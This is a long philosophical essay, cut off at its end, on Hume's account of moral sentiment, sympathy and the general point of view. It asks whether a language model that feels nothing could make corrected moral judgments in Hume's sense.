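# Hume's general point of view and whether an AI can correct sentiments it does not feel

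## What does Hume think a moral judgment is, and what does sympathy contribute?

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who held that moral judgment comes from feeling. On his account, to find a person generous or cruel is to feel a special kind of pleasure or uneasiness at that person's character. Such feelings depend on the judge's own position. For example, people warm more to a friend's kindness than to a stranger's, and they resent a rival's strengths. Hume therefore held that people correct their feelings by judging from a shared standpoint, the general or common point of view, where they set aside their own position and interest and consider how a character affects those who deal with the person. This standard presupposes a judge with feelings to correct. A language model, a program trained on human writing to produce text, can state the verdict the standard calls for but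 may feel nothing. Whether its verdict has the authority of the corrected feeling depends first on what Hume thought the feeling contributes.

Hume set out the theory twice, at length in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Scholars cite the Treatise as T, followed by book, part, section and paragraph numbers, and the Enquiry as EPM. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, notes that Hume thought the Enquiry incomparably the best of his writings and in 1775 asked readers to treat only his later works as his philosophy. But only the Treatise explains in detail how one person comes to feel what another feels. In the Enquiry, Hume treats fellow-feeling as an observable fact about people and implies that he had been wrong to try to explain it by something simpler.

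### Impressions, ideas and the limits of reason

Hume calls everything present to the mind a perception, and he divides perceptions into two kinds. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, he gives the name "impressions" to the forceful ones, which include sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear, and the name "ideas" to their fainter copies in thought. Seeing red in sunshine is an impression, and imagining the same red in the dark is an idea that differs from it only in liveliness. Simple ideas are copied from impressions, so a person who has never eaten a pineapple cannot form an accurate idea of its taste. Hume allows that a man who knows every shade of blue but one can supply the missing shade from imagination, but he thinks this exception is too unusual to upset the rule.

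Hume classes the passions as impressions. In *Division of the Subject*, he calls them secondary because they arise from earlier impressions or from ideas of those impressions. For example, the pain of gout is an original impression, and the grief, hope and fear that follow it are secondary ones.

Hume uses this division to ask whether people tell virtue from vice by comparing ideas or by having an impression. The moral rationalists of his day thought people did it by comparing ideas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Samuel Clarke thought that denying the wrongness of killing an innocent person was as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. Hume replies in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that moral distinctions do not come from reason alone, because moral opinions influence what people do and reason alone cannot.

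The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Hume defends in *Of the influencing motives of the will* by examining the two kinds of reasoning. A merchant can use abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, to work out what he owes, but the sum matters to him only because he wants to pay the debt. People can use reasoning about causes to learn how to get what they want or avoid what they fear, but it leaves them unmoved if they care about neither the cause nor the effect. In both cases the impulse comes from a passion and reason directs it, which is why Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions". He adds that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false, and reason, which is concerned with truth and falsehood, cannot contradict it.

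The argument has well-known gaps. It seems to need the principle that if something cannot produce an action by itself, it also cannot by itself produce anything that can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls this principle doubtful and finds no defence of it in Hume. Hume also says elsewhere in the Treatise that a belief about future pleasure or pain can cause a passion. Millican thinks the claim about truth and falsehood does little more than distinguish the role of reason from that of the will, and notes that Hume left it out when he rewrote the material.

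The argument that remains in Hume's later book, *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, is more modest and harder to attack. Reason has a large share in moral judgment, since only reason can discover what a trait tends to do. But a trait is useful because it tends towards some end, and a person wholly indifferent to that end would be indifferent to the trait too. To judge morally, a person must also feel a preference for human happiness over human misery. Hume therefore suspects that reason and sentiment "concur in almost all moral determinations and conclusions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains that, for Hume, much reasoning may have to come first, but the final verdict comes from sentiment.

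Hume also has an argument that does not depend on motivation. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to that tree as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. If guilt were a relation that reason could detect, Hume argues, it would be present in both cases. He also denies that guilt is a further fact about the deed. At T 3.1.1.26 he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but will not find the vice until he finds a sentiment of disapproval in himself. Hume compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his time had placed in the perceiver's mind.

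### The moral sentiment

For Hume, the impression that distinguishes virtue from vice is a pleasure in the case of virtue and an uneasiness in the case of vice, but plenty of pleasures have nothing to do with morals. Hume, in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, points out that good music and good wine both please, but nobody calls the wine harmonious or praises the flavour of the music. The pleasure of approval also has its own quality, and it arises only when someone considers a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". An enemy's courage can harm those he fights and still command their esteem. Most people confuse the two reactions and think an enemy wicked because he is in their way. Hume thinks that a person of good temper and judgment can keep them apart, much as a listener with a fine ear can admit that an enemy sings well.

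On Hume's view, a person who feels a particular kind of pleasure in contemplating a character in effect feels that the character is virtuous, and does not infer the virtue from the pleasure. He writes that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration", which, read strictly, makes a moral judgment a feeling. Commentators dispute whether that can be his whole view, since he also speaks of moral opinions and beliefs, and the dispute becomes sharper when they consider how we correct our sentiments.

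The feeling is usually so quiet that people mistake it for an idea. Hume calls such states "calm passions". He thinks they are real passions that produce little emotion in the mind, so people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and the general appetite for good. Because these desires work without disturbance, as reasoning does, people take them for reasoning, and what they call a victory of reason over passion is often a calm passion overcoming a violent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* stresses that calm passions can be strong, and Hume uses the phrase "strength of mind" for the habit of letting them prevail. He places the sense of beauty and deformity, in actions as well as in objects, among the calm impressions, but he concedes that the division is "far from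 being exact", since poetry can send people into raptures and love can fade until it is almost imperceptible. A cool tone is therefore poor evidence that a judge has no sentiment.

For Hume, the feeling is directed at a character trait. A single act counts only as a sign of some lasting quality in the person who did it, because only such qualities are "durable" enough to affect sentiments about a person. He adds that acts are better signs of character than words, or even wishes and sentiments.

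### How sympathy works

Hume uses sympathy to explain why a stranger's character pleases or pains people who have nothing to gain or lose by it. Sympathy, in his usage, is a process that carries any feeling from one person to another, cheerfulness and anger as readily as distress. The nearest modern word is "empathy", not "pity". In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume likens people to strings wound to the same tension, where the motion of one passes to the rest.

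His best example, at T 3.3.1.7, is an operation in the days before anaesthetics. Before the surgeon begins, an onlooker sees someone lay out the instruments, arrange the bandages and heat the irons, and sees signs of anxiety in the patient and the assistants. The onlooker at once feels strong pity and terror. Yet "no passion of another discovers itself immediately to the mind", Hume says, so the onlooker can only infer the patient's fear, both from its effects, such as the anxious faces, and from its causes, such as the hot irons.

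At this stage the onlooker has only an idea of fear and does not yet feel it. Hume explains the rest of the process in *Of the love of fame* (T 2.1.11). He holds that ideas differ from impressions only in liveliness, so an idea that became lively enough would turn into the impression it copies. The extra liveliness comes from each person's awareness of himself or herself, which Hume thinks is always vivid and enlivens whatever the mind connects with it. One such connection is resemblance. All human minds are alike in structure, and a shared country, language or temperament strengthens the likeness. Closeness in place, kinship and long acquaintance also connect people. These connections enliven the onlooker's idea of the patient's fear until it becomes fear itself.

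As evidence for the role of these links, Hume cites gentlemen who have lost their money, who often leave home and take up humble work among strangers. They still suffer the contempt of relations who are far away and of neighbours who are not relations, but it hurts less than the contempt of people who are both relations and neighbours. Hume infers that kinship and nearness have their full effect only when they are combined in the same people.

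This account is open to an objection from Hume's own philosophy. Sympathy gets its force from a vivid impression of the self, but Book 1 of the Treatise denies that anyone has a simple idea of a self and leaves only a bundle of successive perceptions. Hume distinguishes the self as it concerns thought from the self as it concerns the passions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that pride, which directs attention to oneself, helps to fill out the thin idea of the self that Book 1 leaves, but Hume does not spell out this reply to the objection.

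Sympathy begins with ordinary reasoning from signs and causes to an idea of what another person feels. Hume says that people at first conceive this feeling as belonging to the other person, as they would conceive any other matter of fact. Someone could get this far, know exactly how frightened the patient is, and feel no fear. They share the fear only when the idea becomes an impression. Experiments would have to show whether anything inside a language model resembles that change.

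### From shared pleasure to approval

Sympathy explains how people come to share one another's feelings. Approving of a character takes a further step, which Hume introduces through beauty. A convenient house or a fertile field pleases people who will never own it. He argues that their pleasure can only come from the owner's, and that they take pleasure in the house or field because it is suited to pleasing its owner. Characters please in the same way. Suppose a stranger has great skill in business and has got himself out of serious difficulties. The observer sees that such skill tends to make its owner prosper, forms an idea of the owner's satisfaction, comes to share it through sympathy, and takes pleasure in the skill as the means to it. This pleasure is esteem when the observer's own interests are not involved.

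Hume uses justice, by which he mainly means respect for property, to show that sympathy is strong enough to produce strong moral approval by itself. He regards justice as a human contrivance whose single acts can do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one. People nevertheless approve of justice in distant countries and past ages, where they have nothing at stake. Hume's explanation is that the whole scheme of justice benefits society, and that only sympathy makes people care about the good of societies not their own. He then extends this explanation to charity, clemency and moderation, on the principle that one should not multiply causes without need. The principle makes the extension reasonable but does not prove it. Commentators also disagree about how the moral sentiments relate to the passions in Hume's account. Some take these sentiments to be forms of love,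 hatred, pride and humility, while others take them to be separate feelings that give rise to those passions.

The traits that win approval turn out to fall under four heads, which Hume lists at T 3.3.1.30. A trait may be

- useful to other people, like generosity or justice;
- useful to the person who has it, like prudence, industry or frugality;
- immediately agreeable to others, like wit and an easy manner;
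- immediately agreeable to the person who has it, as any pleasant passion is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hume's list of four features as an empirical generalisation, not a definition of virtue. On this account, people first identify virtues by the feeling of approval, and then find that every trait they have identified has at least one of the four features. They can also use the list to criticise, as Hume did in the Enquiry when he reclassified the "monkish virtues", including celibacy, fasting and solitude, as vices because they neither serve nor please anyone. A judge who had only the list and a good knowledge of consequences could sort many traits correctly without feeling anything about them.

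### What a language model has to go on

Moral feeling also leaves a trace in language. Hume remarks at EPM 1.10 that every language has one set of words for praise and another for blame, so even a slight knowledge of the language is enough to tell admired qualities from despised ones "without any reasoning". At EPM 5.42, in a passage that Millican also quotes, he adds that people need a common language to talk to one another at all, so its words of praise and blame reflect the general interests of the community rather than each speaker's private situation. We sympathize less with strangers than with friends, but we use the same word for honesty in both.

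A language model takes in this vocabulary on a vast scale. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, engineers run passages of human writing through the network, which assigns probabilities at each point to the words, or pieces of words, that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the word the author actually wrote slightly more probable. Repeating this over a large part of all published text produces a network that can continue almost any passage plausibly. In the second stage, developers turn the network into an assistant that responds to requests instead of just continuing a document. They train it on examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer.

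In the first stage of training, the network learns patterns of human praise and blame, because it can't predict human writing well without predicting the evaluations in it. Novels, obituaries, histories and letters of reference pair descriptions of conduct with words such as "loyal" and "treacherous", and a network that predicted those words at random would score badly. The second stage affects which verdicts the assistant gives and how firmly it gives them, so its answers also reflect the choices of the company that trained it.

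The record has the same weakness as Hume's appeal to language. As Millican points out, people who agree in words may disagree about substance. Thomas Aquinas and Hume could both have written that excessive pride is a vice. But Aquinas meant a desire for one's own excellence that rejects subjection to God, while Hume thought a due degree of pride was among the most useful qualities a person can have.

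## How does the general point of view correct a sentiment?

We sympathize more with people who are close to us or like us. If approval comes from sympathy, it should vary in the same way. Hume raises this objection to his own account at T 3.3.1.14, observing that we give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". Since our approval stays the same while our sympathy varies, it seems to come from something other than sympathy. Rachel Cohon, a Hume scholar, calls this the variability objection.

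Darwall, in *History of Modern Ethics*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of two people of identical character, one near us and the other from a distant age. Through sympathy we share the pleasure or pain of the people whom a character affects, and we are closer to those around the near person. Yet we think the two characters equally good or bad, whereas we would judge them differently if our verdicts simply followed our feelings.

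### Why people correct their feelings

Hume first answers that every theory that bases approval on feeling has the same problem. We take a less lively pleasure in the virtues of a Greek who lived two thousand years ago than in those of a close friend, yet we may esteem both equally. This answer does not solve the problem, and a rationalist could say that theories on which people grasp virtue by reason avoid it. Hume thinks he has already refuted those theories, but he still has to explain how a varying feeling can support a constant judgment.

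Hume notes that each person's position differs from everyone else's and keeps changing, since a stranger may soon become a friend. If people praised and blamed characters only from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another and could not "converse together on any reasonable terms". To prevent this, Hume says, they "fix on some steady and general points of view" and place themselves there in thought whenever they judge.

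These clashes may not be real contradictions. If a man says his sister seems admirable to him and a stranger says he feels no admiration for her, they may both be accurately reporting how she appears from where they stand. Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, agrees that such judgments do not strictly contradict each other, but thinks they feel contradictory. The discomfort of the clash gives people a motive to look for a position from which their judgments will stop shifting. On this reading, ordinary people can reach the general point of view without a theory of it.

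Hume compares the correction to one that people make about beauty. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up. We do not say the face has become less beautiful, because we know how it would affect us if we were nearer. At T 3.3.3.2 he adds that objects look smaller as they recede, but nobody says they shrink. In both cases people correct an appearance by what they know about the effects of distance. Someone who knows the face well can call it beautiful from across the street, even though it still gives them less pleasure at that distance.

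The comparison with the senses has a limit, which *Morality with Humean foundations* (Erwin, 2008) illustrates with a bowl of strawberries. A person who sees them through green glass can judge that they are red, but the judgment does not change how they look. Moral feelings, however, respond to beliefs, so a person who thinks carefully about a character's effects may come to feel differently about that character. Hume allows that the feelings may not change, since he says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments or, where these are stubborn, at least our language.

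### The steps of the correction

The steps of the procedure are clear from T 3.3.1.17–18, T 3.3.1.30 and T 3.3.3.2, though Hume never lists them. The judge first leaves his or her own position, so it no longer matters whether the people a person's character affects are the judge's acquaintances or strangers, countrymen or foreigners.

Hume argues that every spectator has different pleasures and interests, so no spectator's own interest can serve as the standard for all. Only the interests of the person being judged and of the people connected with that person appear the same to everyone, so the judge sympathises with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting standpoint, at least for the natural virtues, as made up of the intimate perspectives of everyone who deals directly with the person. To judge an employer, for instance, the judge would sympathise in turn with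 her staff, her customers and her family.

Hume calls this group a "narrow circle" because he thinks experience shows that human generosity seldom extends beyond friends and family, or at most beyond a person's own country. We do not expect the impossible, so we judge people by whether they are useful and agreeable within their own circle. We can admire a village doctor who looks after her patients well without blaming her for not treating the sick on another continent.

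The judge must also set aside self-interest. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a new rival across the street will probably resent him. To judge his character, she has to ask how he treats the people he deals with, and give her own loss no more weight than she would give anyone else's.

Finally, the judge allows for ordinary selfishness. Hume says we do not blame a man for opposing us when his own interest is at stake, because a certain degree of selfishness is inseparable from human nature. The rival shopkeeper wanted to make a living, as anyone would. Hume does not say how much selfishness to excuse, but his discussion of anger suggests a standard. He says people excuse mild anger because it is natural, and even applaud it when it is milder than most people's (T 3.3.3.7). If selfishness works the same way, a judge has to know how selfish people normally are.

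Hume admits that taking the general point of view often fails to change what people feel. They seldom love warmly what is far away and brings them no benefit, and they seldom forgive opposition to their interests, even when it was justified. They then say that reason requires them to be impartial but that their passions do not change to match. Hume thinks that what they call "reason" here is a calm passion that comes from viewing things at a distance.

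### The servant and Marcus Brutus

At T 3.3.1.16 Hume illustrates the correction by comparing a servant with Marcus Brutus, the Roman senator who helped to kill Julius Caesar in 44 BC and whom Hume calls a renowned patriot. Our servant, if diligent and faithful, may arouse stronger feelings of love and kindness in us than Brutus does when we read about him. But we do not call the servant's character more praiseworthy, because we know that Brutus would excite much more affection and admiration if we were equally close to him.

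A simple calculation can illustrate the reasoning, though the numbers are not Hume's. Suppose the approval a judge feels for a person's character equals its benefit to the people around that person, multiplied by the judge's closeness to those people on a scale from 0 to 1. The servant's character has a benefit of 20 and Brutus's has a benefit of 100. The judge's closeness is 0.9 in the servant's case, because they live together, and 0.05 in Brutus's, because the judge knows him only from books.

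| | Benefit | Actual closeness | Felt approval | Approval at a closeness of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 18 |
| Marcus Brutus | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 90 |

The judge feels more than three times as much approval for the servant. If both were equally close, the judge would feel five times as much for Brutus. Any other shared value for closeness would produce the same order. At 0.5, for instance, the figures would be 10 for the servant and 50 for Brutus. To rank the two characters, the judge only has to treat them as equally close.

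Someone who feels nothing for either man can do this sum, and so can a computer program, but the figures must come from facts about creatures with feelings. The benefits measure how much pleasure or relief a character brings to people. The closeness weight describes how quickly human sympathy fades with distance, which someone could discover only by studying beings who sympathise. A judge who starts from a faint feeling about Brutus also needs this weight, because working back from 5 to 100 requires knowing that distance has cut the feeling to a twentieth. The sum also rests on the assumption that benefits to other people deserve praise, and in Hume's theory sympathy makes us care about those benefits.

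Collier (2010), in *Hume's Theory of Moral Imagination*, applies the same reasoning to blame. A reader may feel livelier resentment towards a local bully who takes children's lunch money than towards the emperor Nero, who murdered his mother. Yet the reader does not think the bully more wicked, and recognises that living under Nero would arouse far greater disgust. On Collier's reading, condemning Nero means saying how one would feel in a situation one is not in.

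Collier also uses the case to show a tension in Hume. If we must sympathise with Nero's victims to condemn him, and if sympathy with suffering makes us care about those who suffer, then we should care a good deal about distant strangers. But Hume's theory of justice assumes that we care about them very little, which is why people had to invent rules of property. Hume addresses this difficulty at T 3.3.1.23. A house may displease a visitor because its plan is inconvenient for the owner, although the visitor would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Feelings must "touch the heart" to control our passions, but they can influence our taste without going beyond the imagination. Collier adds that someone imagining life under Nero never forgets that he is safe in his study, so the imagined distress stays weak.

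### Virtue in rags

Luck, like distance, makes sympathy a poor guide to character. A generous person may, through misfortune, be unable to help anyone, like Hume's good man in a dungeon or a desert. We still approve of his generosity because, as Hume writes, "Virtue in rags is still virtue" (T 3.3.1.19). If we approved of generosity only by sharing the pleasure of those who benefit from it, we would have no reason to approve of his, since there would be no pleasure to share.

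Hume answers with more examples from beauty. A well-planned house pleases us even if we know nobody will ever live in it, and so does fertile land in an uninhabited country. We call a man handsome if his limbs promise strength and activity, even when he will spend the rest of his life in prison. In each case the thing itself is complete, and only the outside circumstances needed for its usual effect are missing. The imagination passes easily from the cause to that effect without considering whether it will occur. Hume attributes this to "general rules", which he says always influence the imagination and sometimes the judgment.

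Chamberlain, in *Hume's "General Rules"*, interprets these rules as causal beliefs that arise automatically from repeated experience, too quickly for reflection to prevent them. Despite the name, nobody consults them. Anyone who has often felt heat near flames will think of heat on seeing a flame. Hume describes a man in an iron cage hung from a high tower, who trembles when he looks down although he knows the bars will hold him. He has learned to associate great heights with falling, and the sight of the drop keeps bringing the idea of a fall to his mind. In the same way, thinking of a prisoner's benevolence brings to mind the happiness that benevolence usually causes, which gives us something to sympathise with even though the prisoner is making nobody happy.

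General rules alone do not put the prisoner on a level with a more fortunate person of the same character. Hume concedes at T 3.3.1.21 that we get a stronger pleasure from a good disposition when good fortune lets it do real good. If we followed this feeling, we would rank the lucky above the unlucky. We avoid doing so by reflecting that a change of fortune could make the successful person just as powerless, and so we separate the disposition from the fortune as far as we can. Habit therefore explains why the prisoner wins any approval at all, and reflection explains why he gets equal credit. (Chamberlain holds, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, that on Hume's principles general rules would already make moral feelings uniform, leaving nothing in them to correct.)

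The first column of the arithmetic must likewise change to show the benefit that a character of that kind usually brings, rather than the benefit it happened to bring in this case. If Brutus had had the same character but spent his whole life in a cell, his figure would still be 100.

The habit of following general rules, which helps people judge the prisoner fairly, can also make them judge unfairly. Hume introduces general rules in Book 1 of the Treatise as the source of prejudice. People who are convinced that an Irishman cannot be witty, or a Frenchman serious, keep their opinion even while they are talking to a witty Irishman. Erwin points out that Hume also describes a second sort of general rule, which people use to check their hasty generalisations and to separate real causes from accidental circumstances. Chamberlain thinks that such checking cannot stop the automatic idea from arising,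 but that a person can turn his attention elsewhere. The man in the cage, for example, can look at the bars instead of the ground. A judge of character also has to separate causes from accidents, because he has to know whether a trait really tends to help people or has only become associated with help, and sympathy cannot supply this knowledge.

### Does the narrow circle give a steady standard?

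Hume adopts the general point of view so that a character will appear the same to everyone who judges it. His critics doubt that sympathy with the narrow circle can produce this agreement. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, collects their objections and concludes that the account in the *Treatise* fails as it stands.

Ben-Moshe credits Darwall with the objection that sympathy with a person's circle varies just as sympathy with the person does. A modern reader is as distant in time from Brutus's friends as from Brutus. Similarly, if two people are judging a factory owner and one of them grew up among the workers, both may sympathise with the workers, but not to the same degree. Loeb makes the same criticism. An instruction to sympathise with the circle does not specify whether to do so as their friend, their countryman or someone indifferent to them, so it "leaves variability in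 sympathy in place".

Loeb's solution is for the judge to sympathise from inside the person's circle, by imagining being one of the people who live and work with the person and considering how the person's character would usually affect them. All judges then occupy the same position, whatever their real distance, so in the arithmetic everyone uses 0.9. Hume's wording gives this some support, since he writes of placing ourselves in a point of view "in our thoughts" and of approaching Brutus as closely as we do the servant. But he also says that when a case is very remote our praise or blame becomes "fainter and more doubtful". Ben-Moshe objects that the circle belongs to the person's own society, so differences in distance return. The solution works well if the verdict only has to state what someone in the circle would feel. It is less convincing if the judge must feel it too, because most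 people would find it harder to imagine themselves among ancient Romans than among their neighbours.

Loeb's solution also gives unequal weight to the interests of the people whom the character typically affects, though all of their interests count. A judge inside the circle sympathises most with its other members, less with their countrymen and less again with foreigners, so an equal harm weighs less when it falls on a foreigner. Many people would reject this consequence, but Loeb accepts it and thinks that Hume would too, since Hume regards some partiality as a normal part of moral judgment.

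Another problem is that the members of a person's circle may experience him differently. Ben-Moshe reports that Cohon and Annette Baier both pointed out that people can show some traits to one group and hide them from another, and that Cohon added that a single trait can affect different people differently. A man may be patient with his customers and harsh with his children, or his frankness may please his colleagues and hurt his wife. Brutus is a hard case because Caesar, who had pardoned him and advanced his career, belonged to his circle as much as the defenders of the republic did, and they cannot all have felt the same about what Brutus did.

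Hume gives part of an answer at T 3.3.3.9, where he writes that we consider a person "with all his relations in society". We ask whether he is a safe companion, an easy friend, a gentle master, an agreeable husband and an indulgent father. Any quality that makes him troublesome to those who live with him counts as a fault, so a man who is harsh at home has a fault even if he is patient in his shop. Hume can deal with hidden traits by the same reasoning that he applies to virtue in rags. We judge a lasting disposition and its usual effects, so cruelty remains a vice when a man conceals it from his friends, and a judge who fails to notice it is mistaken for want of evidence. It is still unclear how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Hume says that a character is perfect if we would wish to stand in every relation of life to that person, provided he also serves himself as well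 as he serves others. This identifies the ideal but does not help us rank people who fall short of it in different ways.

Baier (2006), in *How Wide Is Hume's Circle?*, argues that commentators have applied the narrow circle too broadly. Hume uses the phrase in a section on goodness and benevolence, and she thinks he meant it only for virtues of that kind. He writes of "points of view" in the plural, so we may need a small circle to judge whether someone is affable and a much larger one to judge whether someone is just. Hume would then avoid the odd conclusion that a person's family and friends are enough to show whether he is brave or honest. But at T 3.3.1.30 Hume reviews all the sources of virtue and makes the interests of the person and those connected with him the standard for every one of them, which counts against her reading. Baier can reply that many people may be connected with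 him. Ben-Moshe, too, notes that one of a ruler's circles includes all the citizens of the country.

Ben-Moshe finds in Taylor the objection that even a circle of the right size may consist of prejudiced people. Suppose a landowner's family and friends look down on foreigners and enjoy hearing him mock them. A judge who sympathises with this circle will share the enjoyment, and may then approve of the mockery. A judge who enters the circle in imagination, as Loeb recommends, may also pick up its prejudices, since Hume says that anyone who comes near "diffuses on me all his opinions" (T 3.3.2.2). Taylor (2002), in *Hume on the Standard of Virtue*, argues that the method of correction in the Treatise falls short, and that Hume gives a better account in the Enquiry, where he stresses good judgment and public debate.

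Within the Treatise, Hume can reply that the judge should consider how a character benefits or harms people, and not just adopt the circle's opinion of it. The foreigners whom the landowner mocks also count, though less heavily. Loeb adds that the judge should have whatever information is readily available, even if most members of the circle lack it. Otherwise the judge's verdicts would conflict with those of better-informed people, and with the judge's own verdicts after learning more. Conflicts of these kinds led people to seek a general point of view. Hume never states Loeb's requirement, but it follows naturally from his reasons for making the correction. Meeting the requirement would remove prejudices that depend on false beliefs.

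Some prejudices do not depend on false beliefs. Loeb gives the example of bias against people with a purely cosmetic disfigurement, which might survive full information. He suggests that Hume's judge would ignore the disfigurement, because the judge sympathises with people only as relatives, friends, acquaintances, countrymen or foreigners. Hume mentions these groups repeatedly, and in Loeb's reconstruction each person counts once. But sorting people this way cannot remove a prejudice based on the same categories, and Hume's own examples of prejudice, against the Irish and the French, are about nationality. Ben-Moshe proposes instead that spectators who have sympathised with different circles compare their reactions, so that each could discover biases they would not notice alone.

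## Is a corrected judgment a feeling, or a belief about what one would feel?

Someone who works through Hume's correction ends with a verdict, such as that Brutus deserves more praise than the servant. A language model can produce the same sentence, but whether it has made the same judgment depends on what the sentence expresses when a person says it. If the judgment is a feeling, a system that feels nothing can only produce the words. If it is a belief about what people would feel from the general point of view, the system might hold that belief too, provided it can have beliefs at all. Philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything, but that dispute is not specific to morals. We can set it aside by imagining a system that has beliefs about ordinary matters of fact, such as which foods make people ill, but no feelings, and asking what moral judgments, if any, it could make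 on Hume's theory.

### When only the language changes

Hume allows at T 3.3.1.16 that we may correct only our language where our sentiments are "more stubborn and inalterable". Two paragraphs later he explains what the corrected words mean. We blame a bad action in a history book as much as a recent one nearby. By this, he writes, we mean "that we know from reflection" that the old action would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were in the same position as the recent one.

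Suppose a woman reads about a poisoning in ancient Rome in the same week that a man in the next street poisons his wife. The recent murder horrifies her and the Roman one barely affects her, but she may still say that the two murderers were equally wicked. She cannot be reporting her present feelings, because those are far from equal. On Hume's explanation, she is relying on what she knows about how she would respond to the Roman murder if it had happened nearby.

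Hume makes a similar concession at T 3.3.1.21. He writes that "the passions do not always follow our corrections", but that the corrections are enough to regulate our "abstract notions" and are all we consider when we pronounce on degrees of vice and virtue. The woman's statement therefore counts as her general verdict even if her feelings never change.

These passages suggest that a corrected judgment is a belief. But in the same section Hume insists that moral approval "proceeds entirely from a moral taste" (T 3.3.1.15), and that only the interests considered from the common point of view produce the "particular feeling or sentiment, on which moral distinctions depend" (T 3.3.1.30). Earlier in Book 3 he writes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of" (T 3.1.2.1). *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume* warns that carefully chosen quotations can make Hume seem to support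 several rival modern theories, and that his position may be indeterminate in modern terms. Still, some readings explain the awkward passages better than others, and the readings have very different consequences for a judge without feelings.

### The judgment as a feeling

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flew, Blackburn, Snare and Bricke read Hume as holding that a moral evaluation states no fact and either expresses a feeling or is one. The best textual evidence for this reading is Hume's remark that the feeling itself constitutes our praise (T 3.1.2.3). A more refined version allows an evaluation some factual content but holds that the feeling is what makes it an evaluation. Philosophers often call such views emotivism.

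Hume argues that morals move people to act and reason alone does not, so moral judgments are not products of reason alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they could still be beliefs, and be true or false, because Hume thinks that some beliefs arise directly from the senses and others from sympathy. Many readers go further than he does and conclude from his argument that moral judgments cannot be beliefs, which leads them to emotivism.

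Chamberlain, in *Hume's emotivist theory of moral judgements*, defends emotivism with a different argument, which depends on two claims about the mind. One is that anyone who merely thinks of a useful or agreeable trait immediately feels approval. The habit that makes us approve of virtue in rags also produces this feeling, even in someone who doubts that anyone has the trait.

The other claim is that nobody can have an impression and, at the same moment, an idea that differs from it only in liveliness. Someone looking at a red box is certain that it looks red. If they merely believed that it looked red, they would be admitting that they might be wrong, and nobody can be both certain and uncertain of the same thing. Chamberlain applies this to a newspaper reader who learns of Mother Teresa's generosity. To believe that Mother Teresa is virtuous, the reader would need a lively idea of Mother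 Teresa's character causing approval. But the thought of the generosity makes her feel approval, so she cannot also have a mere idea of that approval, and her judgment consists entirely of the feeling.

The newspaper reader comes from Don Garrett, who used her to argue the opposite. He thinks she can infer from the newspaper's reports that Mother Teresa is virtuous, just as she could learn from someone else that a box is red. In reply, Chamberlain cites Blackburn's contrast between colour and morals. In bad light, we can judge what colour a thing would look in good light without seeing that colour, but when we correct a selfish reaction to somebody's conduct, we get a second, real feeling alongside the selfish one. The thought of a kind person is enough to make people approve, whereas they need inference to learn the colour of a box they cannot see.

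This argument assumes that the thought never fails to produce the feeling. Chamberlain considers a woman whose moral feelings respond to what she witnesses but not to what she reads or remembers. She could believe that Mother Teresa's generosity would move her in the right conditions, yet feel nothing. He grants that such people may well exist, but thinks Hume's view rules them out, because Hume holds that almost every idea brings some emotion with it.

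An unfeeling system resembles this woman more than it resembles Hume's typical human being. No feeling would arise in it to displace a belief, so Chamberlain's second claim would not prevent it from having the belief. But he also holds that a reader who believes Mother Teresa virtuous must associate such a character with the reader's own approval, and a system that has never approved of anything cannot do that. It could still believe that other people approve, just as, on Chamberlain's account, we can believe that monks thought silence a virtue without judging it to be one ourselves. If he is right, the system could know human morality only as a set of facts about what other people approve of.

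If a moral judgment is only a feeling, Hume has trouble explaining how it can be about a particular person. Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, notes that Hume treats each passion as a simple impression that contains no representation. For Hume, a passion is directed at whatever it makes us think of. Suppose that Andrew tells a lie while wearing a knitted cap, and our disapproval makes us think of both Andrew and the cap. We still blame only Andrew. Cohon concludes that making us think of someone is not enough to make a feeling disapproval of that person. A belief that Andrew is dishonest avoids this difficulty because it attributes a property to him. The objection applies to Hume's whole theory of the passions, but it gives some reason to look for a belief within moral judgment.

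### The judgment as a belief about feelings

Another group of readings treats the verdict as a statement of fact. On the descriptive reading, a moral judgment describes the feelings a spectator has, or would have when considering the trait from the general point of view. Chamberlain, borrowing a phrase from the Hume scholar Elizabeth Radcliffe, describes such beliefs as being about "how we would feel" if our own perspectives did not influence us. Hume comes close to the simplest version at T 3.1.1.26, where he says that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that your nature gives you a feeling of blame when you think of it. His explanation at T 3.3.1.18 of what we mean when we blame a distant crime supports the version about what we would feel.

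In one of his proposals, J. L. Mackie took the judgment to be about the trait. On this dispositional reading, to call honesty a virtue is to say that it has the power to cause approval in a suitable spectator. A passage in the Enquiry (EPM App. 1.10) supports this reading, since Hume there defines virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation".

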